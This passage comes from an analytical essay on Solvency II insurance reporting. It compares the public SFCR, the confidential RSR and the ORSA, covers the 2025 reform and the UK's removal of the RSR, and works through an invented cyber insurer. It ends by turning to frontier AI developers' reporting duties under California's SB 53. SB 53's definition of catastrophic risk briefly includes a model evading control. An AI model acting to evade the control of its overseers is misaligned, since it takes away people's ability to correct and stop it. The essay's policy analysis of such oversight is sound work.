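| Summary of material changes, with information on the ORSA (Art. 304(2)) | Dropped |
| Results by line of business against projections (Art. 307(2)(c)) | Dropped |
| Reasons for outsourcing critical functions, and evidence of oversight (Art. 308(8)(a)) | Replaced by a description of the outsourcing policy |
| Complete list of assets (Art. 309(2)(e)) | Dropped |
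| Exposures expected over the planning period (Art. 309(2)(a)) | Dropped, except future concentrations of risk |
| SCR split by type of risk (Art. 311(2)(a)) | Dropped from the RSR; the SFCR includes it |
| Stress tests and their outcome (Art. 309(7)) | Only if the ORSA supervisory report does not cover them |
| Material risks that the SCR does not fully capture (Art. 308(3)(c)) | Only if the ORSA supervisory report does not cover them |
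| Expected SCR and Minimum Capital Requirement (Art. 311(2)(b)) | Only if the ORSA supervisory report does not include them |
| Foreseeable breaches of the capital requirements (Art. 311(5)) | Only if the ORSA supervisory report does not include them |

The supervisor loses little from most of these cuts. The complete list of assets belongs in a table, and insurers without an exemption already report their assets item by item in the templates. The last four rows make the ORSA supervisory report the main place for the insurer's view of its future. This is sensible, since that report normally arrives every year and the full RSR every three years. A thin ORSA will therefore do more damage, although the insurer must still include in the RSR whatever the ORSA report leaves out.

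Dropping the comparison of results with projections is harder to justify. A supervisor can make the comparison from old projections and new templates, but the insurer no longer has to explain in a standard report why it missed its projections. The insurer must give reasons for material changes from the previous year, but these only partly replace that explanation.

The reform adds to the RSR. An insurer that uses a new, more favourable capital treatment for shares it intends to hold for the long term must explain how it would avoid having to sell them in a crisis. If these shares exceed 4% of its assets, or if it would breach its SCR without the treatment, it must quantify the benefit and describe what it would do if it stopped meeting the conditions. The reform also moves some material from the public layer to the confidential one. Article 297 on the SFCR, in EIOPA's *Capital management*,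 currently requires insurers to publish their objectives, policies and processes for managing own funds. From 2027 they will publish only the objectives and report the policies and processes in the RSR.

The industry wanted deeper cuts to the RSR. In its *Response to EC Solvency II Better Regulation consultation*, the trade body Insurance Europe asked the Commission to limit the report to material topics and changes. It also objected to a proposed requirement to project underwriting performance by line of business and region. The final text dropped that breakdown but still requires projections and a full report.

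EIOPA is also shortening its own guidance by deleting 17 of its 39 guidelines on the RSR and SFCR, mostly because the law is already clear enough or has changed. It says it does not intend to lower supervisors' expectations.

EU branches of non-EU insurers file an RSR but, as EIOPA notes, don't have to produce an SFCR. If the EU abolished the RSR, it would need another way to get a written account of those branches.

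### The United Kingdom drops the report

The United Kingdom applied Solvency II from 2016 and kept it after leaving the EU, until it began to write its own version. In June 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, proposed deleting the RSR. Its *CP12/23* (2023) includes the RSR among the reporting requirements that the PRA considers unnecessary for the UK insurance sector. The PRA wanted to reduce complexity and cost, and expected every insurer to benefit to some extent. It also said the remaining requirements would give it the information it needs to supervise insurers.

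The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) had planned to introduce most of the reforms at the end of 2024, but respondents asked it to act sooner on the RSR. The PRA's *Solvency II Review* (2023) explains that the Treasury agreed to delete two provisions of Article 312 from the UK's copy of the Delegated Regulation, one requiring the full report every three years and the other requiring the yearly account of changes. Both duties ended on 31 December 2023, and the PRA's *PS2/24* (2024) confirms the early removal. The accountancy body ICAEW had welcomed the proposal in its response, *CP 12/23* (2023), because it would reduce the burden on all the firms concerned.

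The other layers remained. KPMG's *Solvency II in the UK* (2023) notes that the proposals left the SFCR unchanged, though it might be reviewed later. The Association of British Insurers' *Solvency UK* says that all UK insurers must still carry out an ORSA. The Prudential Regulation Authority also still uses templates, and its *PS18/26* (2026) amends those for supervisory reporting and public disclosure. Its supervisors can ask a company for anything else they need.

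UK insurers have gone through the year-ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025 without an RSR, which is the nearest thing to a test of whether the three-report design needs its middle layer. So far it is a weak test, because failures are too rare for three years to reveal much. If 100 insurers each held exactly their SCR and had calculated it correctly, the expected number to lose all that capital over the three years would be at most 100 × 0.005 × 3 = 1.5, whatever they wrote to their supervisor. Most insurers hold more than their SCR, which makes failures rarer still. With so few failures, the results would look the same even if the supervisor had become slightly worse at spotting trouble.

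The PRA's decision is better evidence of how supervisors use the report. The PRA is unlikely to have dropped the RSR a year ahead of schedule, because companies asked, if it had relied on it. The report's narrative may be nearly three years old, which makes it a poor basis for discussing this year's losses, and the supervisor will have to ask about those anyway.

Dropping the Regular Supervisory Report mainly affects information that no other standard report covers, chiefly internal audit findings, control failures and competitive strategy. EU rules require insurers to report these without being asked, while in the UK someone at the PRA has to think of asking. Relying on the supervisor to ask may work well in one country with an experienced supervisor that knows its large insurers, but less well across 27 member states whose authorities differ in size and experience. That is a reason for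 the EU to keep a common list of questions. Neither the EU nor the UK has proposed relying on the public report alone. Even the UK, which went further, still requires the ORSA and collects confidential figures.

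## The public report and its two audiences

Since 2017 insurers have published the SFCR as a single document for all readers. The reform splits it in two because a report detailed enough for an investment analyst is of little use to someone with a household policy.

### What insurers publish under the old rules

Until the new rules apply, an SFCR opens with a summary and then follows five headings. Article 292, which EIOPA reproduces in its online rulebook, requires a summary that policyholders can understand and that highlights material changes over the year. The article sets that test only for the summary. The body of the report covers:

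- business and performance (Article 293): who owns the company, what it sells and where, and what it earned from insurance and investments;
- system of governance (Article 294): the board, the key functions, pay policy, internal control and outsourcing;
- risk profile (Article 295): underwriting, market, credit, liquidity and operational risk, and what the insurer does to reduce them;
- valuation (Article 296): how the insurer values its assets and liabilities, and where this differs from its financial statements;
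- capital management (Article 297): own funds, the two capital requirements and any breaches of them.

Article 298 covers any other information the insurer chooses to publish. According to EIOPA's text of Article 294, the governance chapter must also include the insurer's own assessment of whether its governance suits its risks.

Utmost Luxembourg's *Solvency and Financial Condition Report Year-End 2025* (2026) follows this plan and describes one life insurance company in 47 pages, less than half the average length that one respondent reported to EIOPA in 2019.

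### Why one document did not fit

A customer halfway through a pension contract mainly wants to know whether the company will be able to pay. An analyst wants to know how far the solvency ratio would fall if interest rates dropped by half a percentage point, and whether a competitor's would fall further. To answer the analyst, the insurer has to explain its models and valuation methods, and the customer has to search through those pages to find out whether the company can pay.

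The test for what to include makes this worse. Article 291, in the European Commission's old text, defines material information the same way as the rules on the RSR, but applies the definition to all the report's users, not only supervisors. In practice, the most demanding reader therefore determines the length of the report. An insurer has to include a new assumption about how long pensioners live if it might change an investor's decision, even if it means nothing to a motorist.

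EIOPA collected views on this in a call for input between December 2018 and February 2019, and set them out in its consultation paper in June 2019. Insurers, external auditors and consumer organisations all contributed. EIOPA groups the comments on auditing by type of contributor, but not the comments on audiences, so readers can't tell how many of the comments on audiences came from people speaking for customers.

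One contributor thought it "hardly feasible" to write a report that satisfied both ordinary policyholders and professionals, and wanted a clearer division between the two audiences without more reports. Another suggested writing the summary for policyholders and the rest for everyone else. A third wanted simpler text with explanations of the main indicators, such as the loss ratio (the share of premiums spent on claims). Some pointed out that shareholders and reinsurers can get detailed information from the insurer or from its financial reports, so a report for policyholders alone could be much shorter.

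A shorter report would have suited customers but left professional users worse off, because they were asking for more information. They wanted every insurer to test its capital against the same set of shocks and to explain why its capital had changed over the year. They also wanted files that software could read and one place to find them all.

One contributor doubted that a change in the law would help, arguing that the quality of the reports depended largely on insurers' own communication habits. EIOPA accepted that better compliance with the existing rules would solve part of the problem. The objection is serious because the law already required an understandable summary, and insurers who wrote poor summaries under that rule could also write a poor policyholder part under a new one.

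EIOPA nevertheless proposed to divide the SFCR into two parts. The part for customers would be concise, balanced and free of promotion, with standard tables and a standard explanation of the capital requirements. The part for other readers would combine risk and capital management, leaving four headings instead of five. It would include a fixed set of sensitivity tests, such as a 25% fall in share prices, a half-point rise or fall in interest rates and a 10% increase in the rate at which customers cancel. It would also break down the year's change in own funds by cause.

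### The two parts from 2027

Directive 2025/2 adopted the split. The new Article 51 requires the insurer to publish both parts together and identify each clearly. The table compares their main contents under the amended Delegated Regulation.

| Subject | Policyholder part (Art. 292) | Professional part (Arts. 293 to 297a) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Underwriting and investment results in total, in simple terms | Results compared with the previous year, with investment income, expenses, gains and losses |
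| Capital | Both capital requirements, eligible own funds and the ratios, for two years | Own funds by class and the reasons for changes; the SCR by type of risk; internal model methods |
| Risks | Material risks, how they have changed and what the insurer does to reduce them | Sensitivity to material risks, concentrations and off-balance-sheet exposures |
| Breaches of the SCR | Every breach, with its cause, consequences and remedies | Significant breaches, with the largest shortfall |
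| Governance | No section | Board, key functions, pay policy and outsourced functions |
| Valuation | No section | Methods, main assumptions and uncertainty |
| Climate and sustainability | Sustainability risks, and whether the insurer publishes a transition plan | Also targets, and whether climate exposure is material |

The insurer may not omit or shorten required information to keep the policyholder part within its five-page limit. Meeting the limit should be easy for a company with a simple business, but it will be harder for one that has breached its SCR, merged with a rival and changed its main risks in the same year.

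About 130 words of the five pages are the same for every insurer, because the European Commission wrote the explanation of the capital requirements. A common text stops companies from describing the SCR in flattering terms. The recitals call for a text that a layperson can easily understand, but the official explanation describes capital as covering losses "on a going-concern basis as well as in the event of winding-up". It also says the SCR absorbs "significant unforeseen losses" over one year, without mentioning the one-in-200 standard. A reader who sees a ratio of 100% could easily think the company safer than it is.

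The language rules apply mainly to insurers that sell across borders. A Portuguese customer of a Luxembourg insurer that operates in Portugal can ask for the policyholder part in Portuguese, but not the professional part. The insurer must mention this right in the first lines of the policyholder part. If no Portuguese version is online, the insurer has 10 working days to send one. It may use machine translation if it tells the customer, and it doesn't have to pay for a certified translation. According to EIOPA, national law still determines the language of the SFCR in general.

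In the professional part, Article 295 disappears and most of its subject matter moves into Article 297, so that readers find an insurer's risks next to the capital it holds against them. Insurers no longer have to publish an assessment of their own governance, which is a small loss because few companies would report that their governance was inadequate. They do have to name the companies to which they outsource critical functions, so an analyst will be able to see whether several insurers rely on the same cloud provider.

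The insurer may also replace text in the professional part with links to its other public reports. This addresses a frequent complaint in 2019 that the chapters on performance and valuation repeated the annual accounts. The other report must cover the same period and be at least as broad and detailed. The link must point to the relevant section or page and work for at least five years. Links shorten the report, but an analyst may need three documents open to follow one subject. The policyholder part must be complete without links, except those to transition plans and to versions in other languages.

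### From the proposal to the law

The final text gives customers less information than EIOPA proposed. EIOPA's 2019 proposal was for the policyholder part to break down underwriting results by material line of business, state whether the insurer used the standard formula or an internal model, and describe the outsourcing of work that directly affects customers, such as claims handling. The new Article 292 includes none of these. The first two would mean little to most people, but the third is a loss. A customer with a burst pipe has more reason than an analyst to know that another company decides whether to pay the claim, but only the professional part will identify that company.

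Analysts didn't get everything they were promised either. The new Article 297 requires insurers to publish the methods, assumptions and results of a sensitivity analysis for material risks, but it doesn't prescribe EIOPA's list of shocks. Unless the templates or guidelines impose a common set, one insurer may test a 20% fall in share prices and another a 30% fall. The directive makes sensitivity information compulsory for insurers that matter to the stability of the EU's financial systems. Article 297 doesn't repeat that restriction, so it's unclear how much a smaller company must publish. The breakdown of changes in own funds is also looser than the one EIOPA drafted.

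Separate legislation still provides for a central collection of reports. Lowet explains in a commentary on the reform that the information in SFCRs will go to national collection points and eventually to the European Single Access Point, a planned EU portal for companies' public information.

The most debatable choice is where to report the effect of the permitted interest-rate adjustments. A life insurer might have a solvency ratio of 150% with the adjustments but only 105% without them. The policyholder part will show 150%, and the professional part will show the effect of removing the adjustments. This split rests on an assumption in the directive's recitals that the effect is not relevant to an average policyholder's decisions.

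There is a reasonable case for reporting only the 150% ratio, because it is the official figure, the adjustments are lawful, and a second figure would need an explanation that few readers would finish. But the adjustments matter most for long-term contracts, whose holders can't easily leave. Five pages is enough room to include a sentence saying that the ratio depends heavily on an adjustment.

### Who publishes less, and when

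The exceptions mostly depend on whether a company sells to the public. Reinsurers sell to other insurers, so they may leave out the policyholder part. Captive insurers may also leave it out if they provide no compulsory liability insurance and insure only their own group, apart from a small amount of business covering individuals. These captives can also limit the professional part to tables. Captive reinsurers get the same treatment under stricter conditions, including a limit on how much they lend to their own group.

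A group's SFCR has no policyholder part, because people hold contracts with a particular company, not with the group that owns it. A group may publish one report covering itself and its subsidiaries. It may then replace most of a subsidiary's information with references to equivalent information about the group, but not in the subsidiary's policyholder part.

Small and non-complex insurers need to publish a full report only every three years. In the years between, they must still write the part for policyholders, but the part for professional readers can consist of just the required tables, without explanation. In 2019, one contributor had suggested a three-year cycle for all insurers.

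Insurers will have 18 weeks after their financial year ends to publish the report, up from 14 under the old rules, according to the trade magazine Captive International. A company whose year ends on 31 December 2027 will have until 5 May 2028 to publish its first new-style report.

### Who checks the public figures

The supervisor and the public receive an SFCR at the same time, so the supervisor doesn't approve it beforehand and can find errors only after publication. EIOPA cited this in 2019 as an argument for an external audit.

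The directive did not then require an audit, and national rules differed widely. EIOPA counted eight member states with no audit of Solvency II figures, including France, Finland and Hungary, and 17 with some form of audit. In Germany, Denmark and Liechtenstein, the audit covered only the balance sheet. In the other 14, including Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, it also covered own funds and the capital requirement, though some made exceptions for small companies or internal models. The count is approximate because Liechtenstein is not in the EU and the table omits four of the 28 countries that were then members.

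Supervisors in countries where the report is audited all thought the audit useful. They routinely saw material corrections between an insurer's unaudited quarterly return and its final published figures, and the insurers attributed these to the audit. That is fairly good evidence that audits catch errors, because companies have little reason to credit an auditor with finding their mistakes. But EIOPA didn't report how many corrections there were or how large they were, so nobody could estimate from this how many unaudited reports in France or Finland were wrong.

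Insurers objected to the cost of the audit, which one put at several million euros a year. Another complained that the audit took two to three weeks out of the time available to prepare the reports. They also argued that supervisors and internal auditors already checked the figures, and that an outside auditor would debate actuarial assumptions that were the supervisor's responsibility. Some noted, however, that the boards of small insurers in the United Kingdom valued the reassurance enough to offset part of the cost.

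A contributor from the group that included consumer organisations reported finding many mistakes in the published tables and wanted the whole report audited. Another member of the group replied, in effect, that supervisors should have enough staff to do the checking themselves. The audit firms, which would earn fees from an audit, favoured one. They also gave a useful warning that readers may trust a figure because they wrongly assume an auditor has checked it.

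EIOPA considered leaving audit requirements to member states, requiring an audit of the balance sheet, or requiring one that also covered own funds and both capital requirements. It chose the balance sheet as the minimum because the other calculations start from it, and judged that the wider audit would cost more than it was worth. EIOPA had little data to support that judgement, and in the same paper it asked insurers what their audits cost.

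Directive 2025/2 follows this choice by adding Article 51a, which requires a statutory auditor or audit firm to audit the balance sheet in the SFCR. Registered actuaries who meet binding standards may continue to audit technical provisions in member states that already allowed this on 28 January 2025. Member states may extend the audit to other parts of the report.

Small and non-complex insurers and captives are exempt unless their member state decides otherwise. EIOPA had opposed such exemptions because it believed every policyholder deserves the same assurance, whatever the insurer's size, although it acknowledged that fees might take a larger share of a small insurer's premiums. The directive exempts small insurers because they are not expected to matter for the Union's financial stability. That doesn't answer EIOPA's objection, because a small insurer's failure can harm its policyholders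 without threatening financial stability.

Even an audit checks only part of the solvency ratio. The invented insurer from the first section has own funds of €150 million and an SCR of €100 million. If its auditor finds that it has undervalued its liabilities by €20 million, own funds fall to €130 million and the ratio to 130%, ignoring tax and any effect on the SCR. If instead the balance sheet is right but the company has miscalculated its SCR, which should be €120 million, the true ratio is 150 ÷ 120 = 125%, and a balance-sheet audit could miss the error.

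EIOPA had proposed publishing the auditor's opinion with the SFCR, but under Article 51a the insurer sends the auditor's report, with the nature and results of the audit, to the supervisor. The professional part must name the auditor and state the scope of the audit, but Article 292 doesn't require either in the policyholder part. A customer may therefore read the 150% without learning that nobody outside the company has audited the SCR used to calculate it.

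The public report also has two layers, but customers are allowed to read both. They may lack the time, language or technical knowledge to use the professional part, whereas professional secrecy bars them from reading the RSR. A journalist or consumer organisation can read both public parts and point out that a reassuring ratio depends on an adjustment. This gives the insurer a reason to write its five pages for customers fairly, provided that someone compares the two parts.

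## How the rules divide one fact among the reports

The Delegated Regulation has a separate list of contents for each report, and no article sets out in general terms which facts to publish and which to report in confidence. An insurer that learns something new about itself therefore has to check it against every list. The lists follow some fairly consistent sorting rules. A few of these are explicit in the law, and others are inferences from what the lists include and leave out.

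### Sorting rules the law states

The law sorts facts partly by what each reader needs. Under its materiality tests, a fact is material if leaving it out could influence the reader. These tests alone can't divide facts between the public and the supervisor, because the European Commission's new Article 291, like the old one, includes supervisors among the users of the public report. Anything that could change a supervisor's mind is therefore material under both tests.

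The lists therefore mostly determine which report a fact goes in, and how much the insurer has to write under each item depends on materiality. For example, under the new Article 294, the professional part must cover material transactions with board members. An insurer could leave out a €5,000 loan to a director but would have to include one of €5 million.

The law also protects commercially sensitive information, but an insurer needs its supervisor's permission to leave it out of the SFCR. *The SFCR and Other Public Reporting*, a chapter of The Standard Formula, the law firm Skadden's 2024 guide to Solvency II, gives two grounds for permission: publishing the information would give competitors a significant undue advantage, or the insurer owes confidentiality to policyholders or a business partner.

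The law has a rule on the level of detail only for the quantitative templates. Both versions of Article 304 require these templates to specify "in greater detail" what the SFCR and the RSR present. The article does not require the RSR to be more detailed than the SFCR.

### Sorting rules inferred from the lists

The RSR usually covers a subject more fully than the SFCR. Under EIOPA's guidelines for the new rules, an insurer should list its material subsidiaries and other material related companies in the SFCR, and all its subsidiaries, related companies and branches in the RSR. A dormant subsidiary, for example, would appear only in the RSR.

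Commercial sensitivity also seems to have shaped the lists of what each report must cover. The RSR covers strategy, competitive position and the reinsurance an insurer is thinking of buying, but the SFCR has no matching items. An insurer doesn't need permission to keep its pricing plans out of the SFCR, because the rules don't require it to publish them. No article gives commercial sensitivity as the reason for this difference, though it is the obvious one.

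The rules also tend to divide facts by time. The SFCR mostly covers the year that has ended and compares it with the year before, while the RSR adds projections over the insurer's planning period. But the new SFCR must include climate and sustainability targets, which concern the future. Insurers that still use a transitional deduction, which eases them into Solvency II's way of valuing liabilities, must also publish their prospects of depending on it less by the time it expires. And the RSR includes plenty about the past, such as the findings of internal audits.

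Finally, the public gets a standard measure of the insurer's capital needs, the SCR, while the supervisor also gets the insurer's own view. The main exception is insurers that use an internal model, because their published SCR comes from that model, which the supervisor has approved. If the supervisor has required an estimate under the standard formula, the new Article 311 puts that estimate in the RSR, so only the supervisor sees it. The professional part must explain the main differences between the two methods, but Article 297 doesn't require it to give the standard-formula amount.

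The public gets the figure with legal force, the SCR. An insurer is in breach when its own funds fall below the SCR, whichever method produced it, but falling below its own estimate of its needs has no such automatic consequence.

### What links the reports

Annex XX to the Delegated Regulation sets the order of the headings. The old Article 304, as shown on EIOPA's website, requires the RSR to follow the structure that Annex XX lays down for the SFCR. The new rules give each report its own structure, in Section A of the annex for the SFCR and Section B for the RSR, but both reports still have the same four main headings, and many of their subsections have the same numbers. Section D.6, for example, covers reinsurance and other ways of reducing risk in both reports, so a supervisor who doubts the public account of an insurer's reinsurance can compare the two sections.

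The supervisor also receives everything the public receives. Article 304 requires the insurer to submit the SFCR, any later update, and any equivalent information published elsewhere that the SFCR refers to. Such references will matter more under the new rules, which let insurers replace text in the professional part with links. From 2027 the insurer must also send both parts in a searchable form and tell the supervisor exactly where they are on its website.

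If the supervisor lets an insurer leave an item out of the public SFCR, Article 304(1)(b) requires the insurer to put it in the confidential RSR, under both the old text and the new. Suppose an insurer has promised confidentiality to the company that runs its fraud detection, a function the insurer considers critical. The new SFCR has to name such companies, but the supervisor could let the insurer omit the name. The insurer would then have to give it in the RSR.

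Other provisions keep this exception narrow. The Skadden guide explains that, under the old rules, a supervisor cannot let an insurer withhold information on capital management, so the solvency ratio always stays public. Permission lasts only as long as the reason for it, and the insurer must tell the supervisor when that reason ends. The reform does not change this. Article 53 of the 2009 directive also requires the insurer to state in the public SFCR that it has left something out, and why.

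Guideline 32 of EIOPA's 2015 guidelines bars insurers from signing confidentiality agreements in order to avoid disclosure. EIOPA's revised set deletes it from 30 January 2027, after which no guideline will directly forbid such agreements.

The requirement to move withheld items to the RSR also has gaps. It covers Articles 293 to 297 but does not mention the new Article 297a on sustainability. Timing is a more practical problem, because most insurers publish an SFCR every year but may have to submit a full RSR only every third year. An item withheld in 2028 might therefore not appear in an RSR until 2030. The supervisor would at least know that something was missing, since it gave permission to withhold the item, and could ask for the details sooner.

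### Are the layers nested?

Layers are nested if each more confidential layer contains everything in the less confidential ones. Solvency II's layers are nested by law in terms of what each reader receives. The supervisor gets the whole SFCR as well as its own reports, so it receives everything the insurer tells the public in the SFCR.

The RSR covers the same subjects as the public SFCR, most of them in more depth, but it does not repeat everything in the SFCR. Under the new rules, for example, the current solvency ratio is required in the SFCR but not in the RSR. EIOPA describes the RSR as "complementary to the SFCR", and its guidance for EU branches of non-EU insurers illustrates this. Those branches publish no SFCR, so EIOPA expects them to apply its guidelines for both reports, where relevant, when they write their RSR.

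The public part for policyholders can also include facts that the public part for professionals omits. From 2027 the policyholder part must report every breach of the SCR, while the professional part needs to report only significant ones. A customer might therefore read about a brief €1 million shortfall that the insurer has left out of the longer part written for analysts. This may just be an accident of drafting, since it is hard to see why anyone would want it.

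The ORSA supervisory report deals with whether the legal capital requirement is right for the particular insurer, whereas the SFCR and the RSR describe the company under headings that apply to every insurer. Even a full account of the SCR calculation wouldn't show how much capital the insurer's board thinks it needs. No rule requires the ORSA report to follow Annex XX, and the reform leaves its list of contents, in Article 306, unchanged.

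An insurer's forecasts and stress tests could fit in either confidential report, so the new rules make the RSR a fallback for several such items.

### Who benefits from the shared structure

One contributor to EIOPA's 2019 review complained that the public report (SFCR) follows supervisors' interests, and traced the problem to Recital 112 of the Delegated Regulation, which explicitly links the report's structure to that of the regular supervisory report (RSR). The contributor proposed that supervisors no longer be treated as readers of the SFCR, so that its designers could start from the questions the public is likely to ask.

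A shared structure makes the reports easy to compare. A supervisor can quickly find the public and confidential accounts of a subject and see whether they agree. Another comment in the same review pointed out that supervisors must still be able to validate and challenge what insurers publish. A fixed order also helps analysts, since someone comparing 30 insurers knows where to find the own funds in each report.

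But analysts would get that benefit from any layout all the public reports shared. Only the supervisor gains directly when the public report's layout matches the confidential one's, because only the supervisor has both. Other readers gain indirectly if the supervisor compares them and catches a public report that gives the wrong impression.

The reform keeps the professional part in line with the RSR and mostly frees the policyholder part from having to match it. This seems a reasonable compromise, because an investment analyst can skip a chapter on board committees, but a customer who reaches one may well give up on the report.

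### One insurer and its cyber risk

The example of an invented insurer shows how the rules work together. The insurer uses the standard formula, and on 31 December 2027 it has own funds of €320 million and an SCR of €200 million. That date is late enough for the new rules to apply to its annual reports.

solvency ratio = 320 ÷ 200 = 160%

The company sells cover against cyberattacks to thousands of small businesses, many of which use the same cloud provider. One attack on that provider could bring claims from most of them at once. In its ORSA, the company concludes that the standard formula misses this risk. Using its own model, the company estimates a once-in-200-years cyber loss of €150 million.

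Adding the whole €150 million to the SCR would be too cautious, because the company is unlikely to have its worst cyber year and its worst year for everything else at the same time. If the two kinds of loss are unrelated, a common approximation is to add the squares of the two amounts and take the square root:

overall solvency needs = √(200² + 150²) = €250 million

own funds ÷ overall solvency needs = 320 ÷ 250 = 128%

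The company also runs a stress test on a severe but less extreme attack, which would cost it €110 million and leave own funds of €210 million. Ignoring tax and any change in the SCR, the result is:

210 ÷ 200 = 105%

It would still meet the legal requirement, with €10 million to spare, but would have only 84% of the capital it thinks it needs.

The table shows where each fact goes, assuming a full RSR is due for 2027. The article numbers are from the amended Delegated Regulation.

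| Fact | ORSA supervisory report | RSR | Professional part | Policyholder part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own funds of €320m, SCR of €200m, ratio of 160% | Both amounts, for comparison (Art. 306(c)) | Expected future own funds (Art. 311(1)(c)); expected future SCR if not in the ORSA report (Art. 311(2)(a)) | Amounts and ratio (Art. 297(2)(a)) | Amounts and ratio for two years (Art. 292(3)(b)) |
| Overall solvency needs of €250m, 128% | Amount, compared with the SCR and own funds (Art. 306(c)) | Description of the ORSA process (Art. 308(4)) | How the insurer determined its needs, but not the amount (Art. 297(8)) | Not required |
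| Cyber risk that the SCR misses | Description, with figures if the deviation is significant (Art. 306(d)) | The concentration of risk and how the insurer will manage it (Art. 311(7)); other information on the risk only if not in the ORSA report (Art. 311(10)) | Description of the concentration, if material (Art. 297(5)(a)) | Description, if the risk is material (Art. 292(3)(d)) |
| Cyberattack costing €110m, leaving 105% | Result, method and main assumptions (Art. 306(a) and (b)) | Only if not in the ORSA report (Art. 311(11)) | Outcome of sensitivity analysis, but the scope is unclear (Art. 297(2)(b)) | Not required |

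The company reports the 160% ratio to every audience, but reports its €250 million estimate of its capital needs only to the supervisor. EIOPA's text of Article 306 requires it to compare that estimate with its own funds but doesn't require a percentage, so the company could present the comparison as 128% or as a surplus of €70 million. An analyst who reads the professional part may learn that the estimate includes an allowance for cyber risk, but not that the allowance is €50 million.

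Analysts should learn about the cyber risk from the professional part's description of material risk concentrations. Article 297(5)(a) requires this description whether or not the SCR captures the concentrations, and thousands of customers relying on one cloud provider are such a concentration. The new Article 297(2)(h) does not cover the cyber risk, because it applies only to material risks that the SCR calculation captures. Customers should learn about the risk too, because the policyholder part must describe all the material risks the company is exposed to. But no specific item in either part requires the company to say that its SCR leaves the risk out.

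The hardest of these questions is whether the company must publish the 105%. Under the old rules it fairly clearly would have to, because Article 295 requires the SFCR to give the methods, assumptions and outcome of stress testing and sensitivity analysis for material risks and events, as Skadden's guide sets out. The new Article 297(2)(b) keeps the sensitivity analysis but no longer mentions stress testing. A sensitivity analysis often changes one assumption by a set amount, such as a half-point rise in interest rates, while a stress test works through a severe event. The company could therefore argue that its cyber test is purely a stress test and belongs only in the ORSA report. But the new article still refers to "material risks and events", which suggests that a major cyberattack should count.

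It is also unclear whether the article covers every insurer or, like the directive's requirement, only those relevant to financial stability. EIOPA (2026) published a question about this, submitted on 1 April. The questioner had learned that, in workshops for member states, the Commission appeared to treat the article as implementing the directive's narrower requirement. If so, do other insurers have to publish anything on sensitivity? If the article applies to everyone, what more must the systemically relevant insurers disclose? EIOPA forwarded the question to the Commission, and the published entry contains no answer. The invented insurer can't be sure that it has to publish the 105% unless it is large enough to matter for financial stability.

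### How an accurate ratio can mislead

The 160% is accurate because the company has applied the formula correctly, but it misleads anyone who takes it as a measure of all the company's risks. The public version of an AI developer's risk report could mislead similarly if every statement in it were true but the omitted passages would change a reader's mind.

Suppose a rival has own funds of €300 million, an SCR of €200 million and no cyber business. In its ORSA, it uses the same methods as the cyber insurer and concludes that it needs exactly €200 million, so its ratio is 150% on both measures. A broker who compares the public ratios will rank the cyber insurer above the rival, at 160% to 150%, although it is well behind, at 128%, on the companies' own assessments.

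Publishing the 128% would cause problems of its own. Insurers choose their own methods for the ORSA, so a cautious company that wanted enough capital for a once-in-500-years loss would look weaker than a careless one that planned for a once-in-50-years loss. Companies would also have a reason to estimate their needs lower, and the supervisor would lose the figure they are most candid about. These are good reasons to keep the amount confidential, but weaker ones for not mentioning the gap at all. The company could state in one sentence that the SCR does not fully reflect its cyber risk and that it holds extra capital for this reason, without revealing its model or prices.

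The 105% could also mislead, even if the company published it, because the company chose which attack to test. Its own funds exceed the SCR by €120 million, so any larger loss would put it in breach. The €150 million loss in its own model would leave €170 million, or 85% of the SCR. Article 297(2)(b) provides some protection because the company must publish its methods and assumptions along with the outcome, so an analyst can ask why the test stopped at €110 million.

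The standard tests that EIOPA proposed in 2019 would not have exposed this weakness. The closest of the 13 tests was a 10% increase in claims relative to premiums, far milder than one attack on thousands of customers. One contributor opposed a fixed format, arguing that the tests should reflect each insurer's own risks. EIOPA responded by letting insurers add their own tests to the standard ones. This combination would probably have served analysts better than either approach alone.

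Both public parts also have a general item for other material information. If knowing that the company thinks it needs €50 million more than the law requires would change an investor's decision, there is a fair argument that the company must disclose it. The company could reply that Article 297(8) deals specifically with its overall solvency needs and requires it to explain only how it determined them. Either reading is possible under the text, and a company that doesn't want to publish the figure will presumably prefer the second.

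A different duty applies when a figure was correct on publication but no longer is. Under Article 54 of the directive and Article 302 of the Delegated Regulation, an insurer must update its SFCR after a major development that significantly affects the report's relevance. The new Article 302 requires it to publish a dated update as soon as possible, in place of the earlier version. Suppose the €110 million attack happens in July 2028, two months after the company published its figure of 160%, and reduces that figure to 105%. In 2019 EIOPA wanted better guidance on what counts as a major development, but a fall of this size surely would.

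The threat of being sued probably adds little. The Standard Formula, Skadden's guide, notes that neither the directive nor the UK rulebook sets out what directors risk if an SFCR is inaccurate or misleading. It suggests that someone might be able to sue directors in England for negligent misstatement, but that the claim would be hard to establish. A claim based on a correctly calculated 160% would be even harder to establish.

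The supervisor is in a better position than an investor or a court because it can read the 160% and the €250 million together. It can question the insurer about the difference and about how the SFCR describes the cyber risk. If it agrees that the SCR misses a significant risk, it can in exceptional cases impose a capital add-on. An add-on of €50 million would raise the SCR to €250 million, and the company would have to publish a ratio of 128%.

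## Who receives what from frontier AI developers today

An insurance supervisor receives all of an insurer's regular reports, public and confidential, so it can compare them. No authority receives all of a frontier AI developer's reports. California gets short confidential summaries about the models a company uses internally, while the European Commission's AI Office gets longer reports about models on the European market. The fullest account of a risk may go only to the developer's own staff and reviewers it has chosen.

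These arrangements are new. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's law since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

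SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law sets the size of the loss but gives no probability, so two developers can disagree about how likely a catastrophe has to be before it counts as a material risk. For the SCR, by contrast, insurers calculate the size of a loss at a fixed probability of one in 200.

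A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, the safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The developer chooses its own thresholds, but it must comply with the framework it publishes. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

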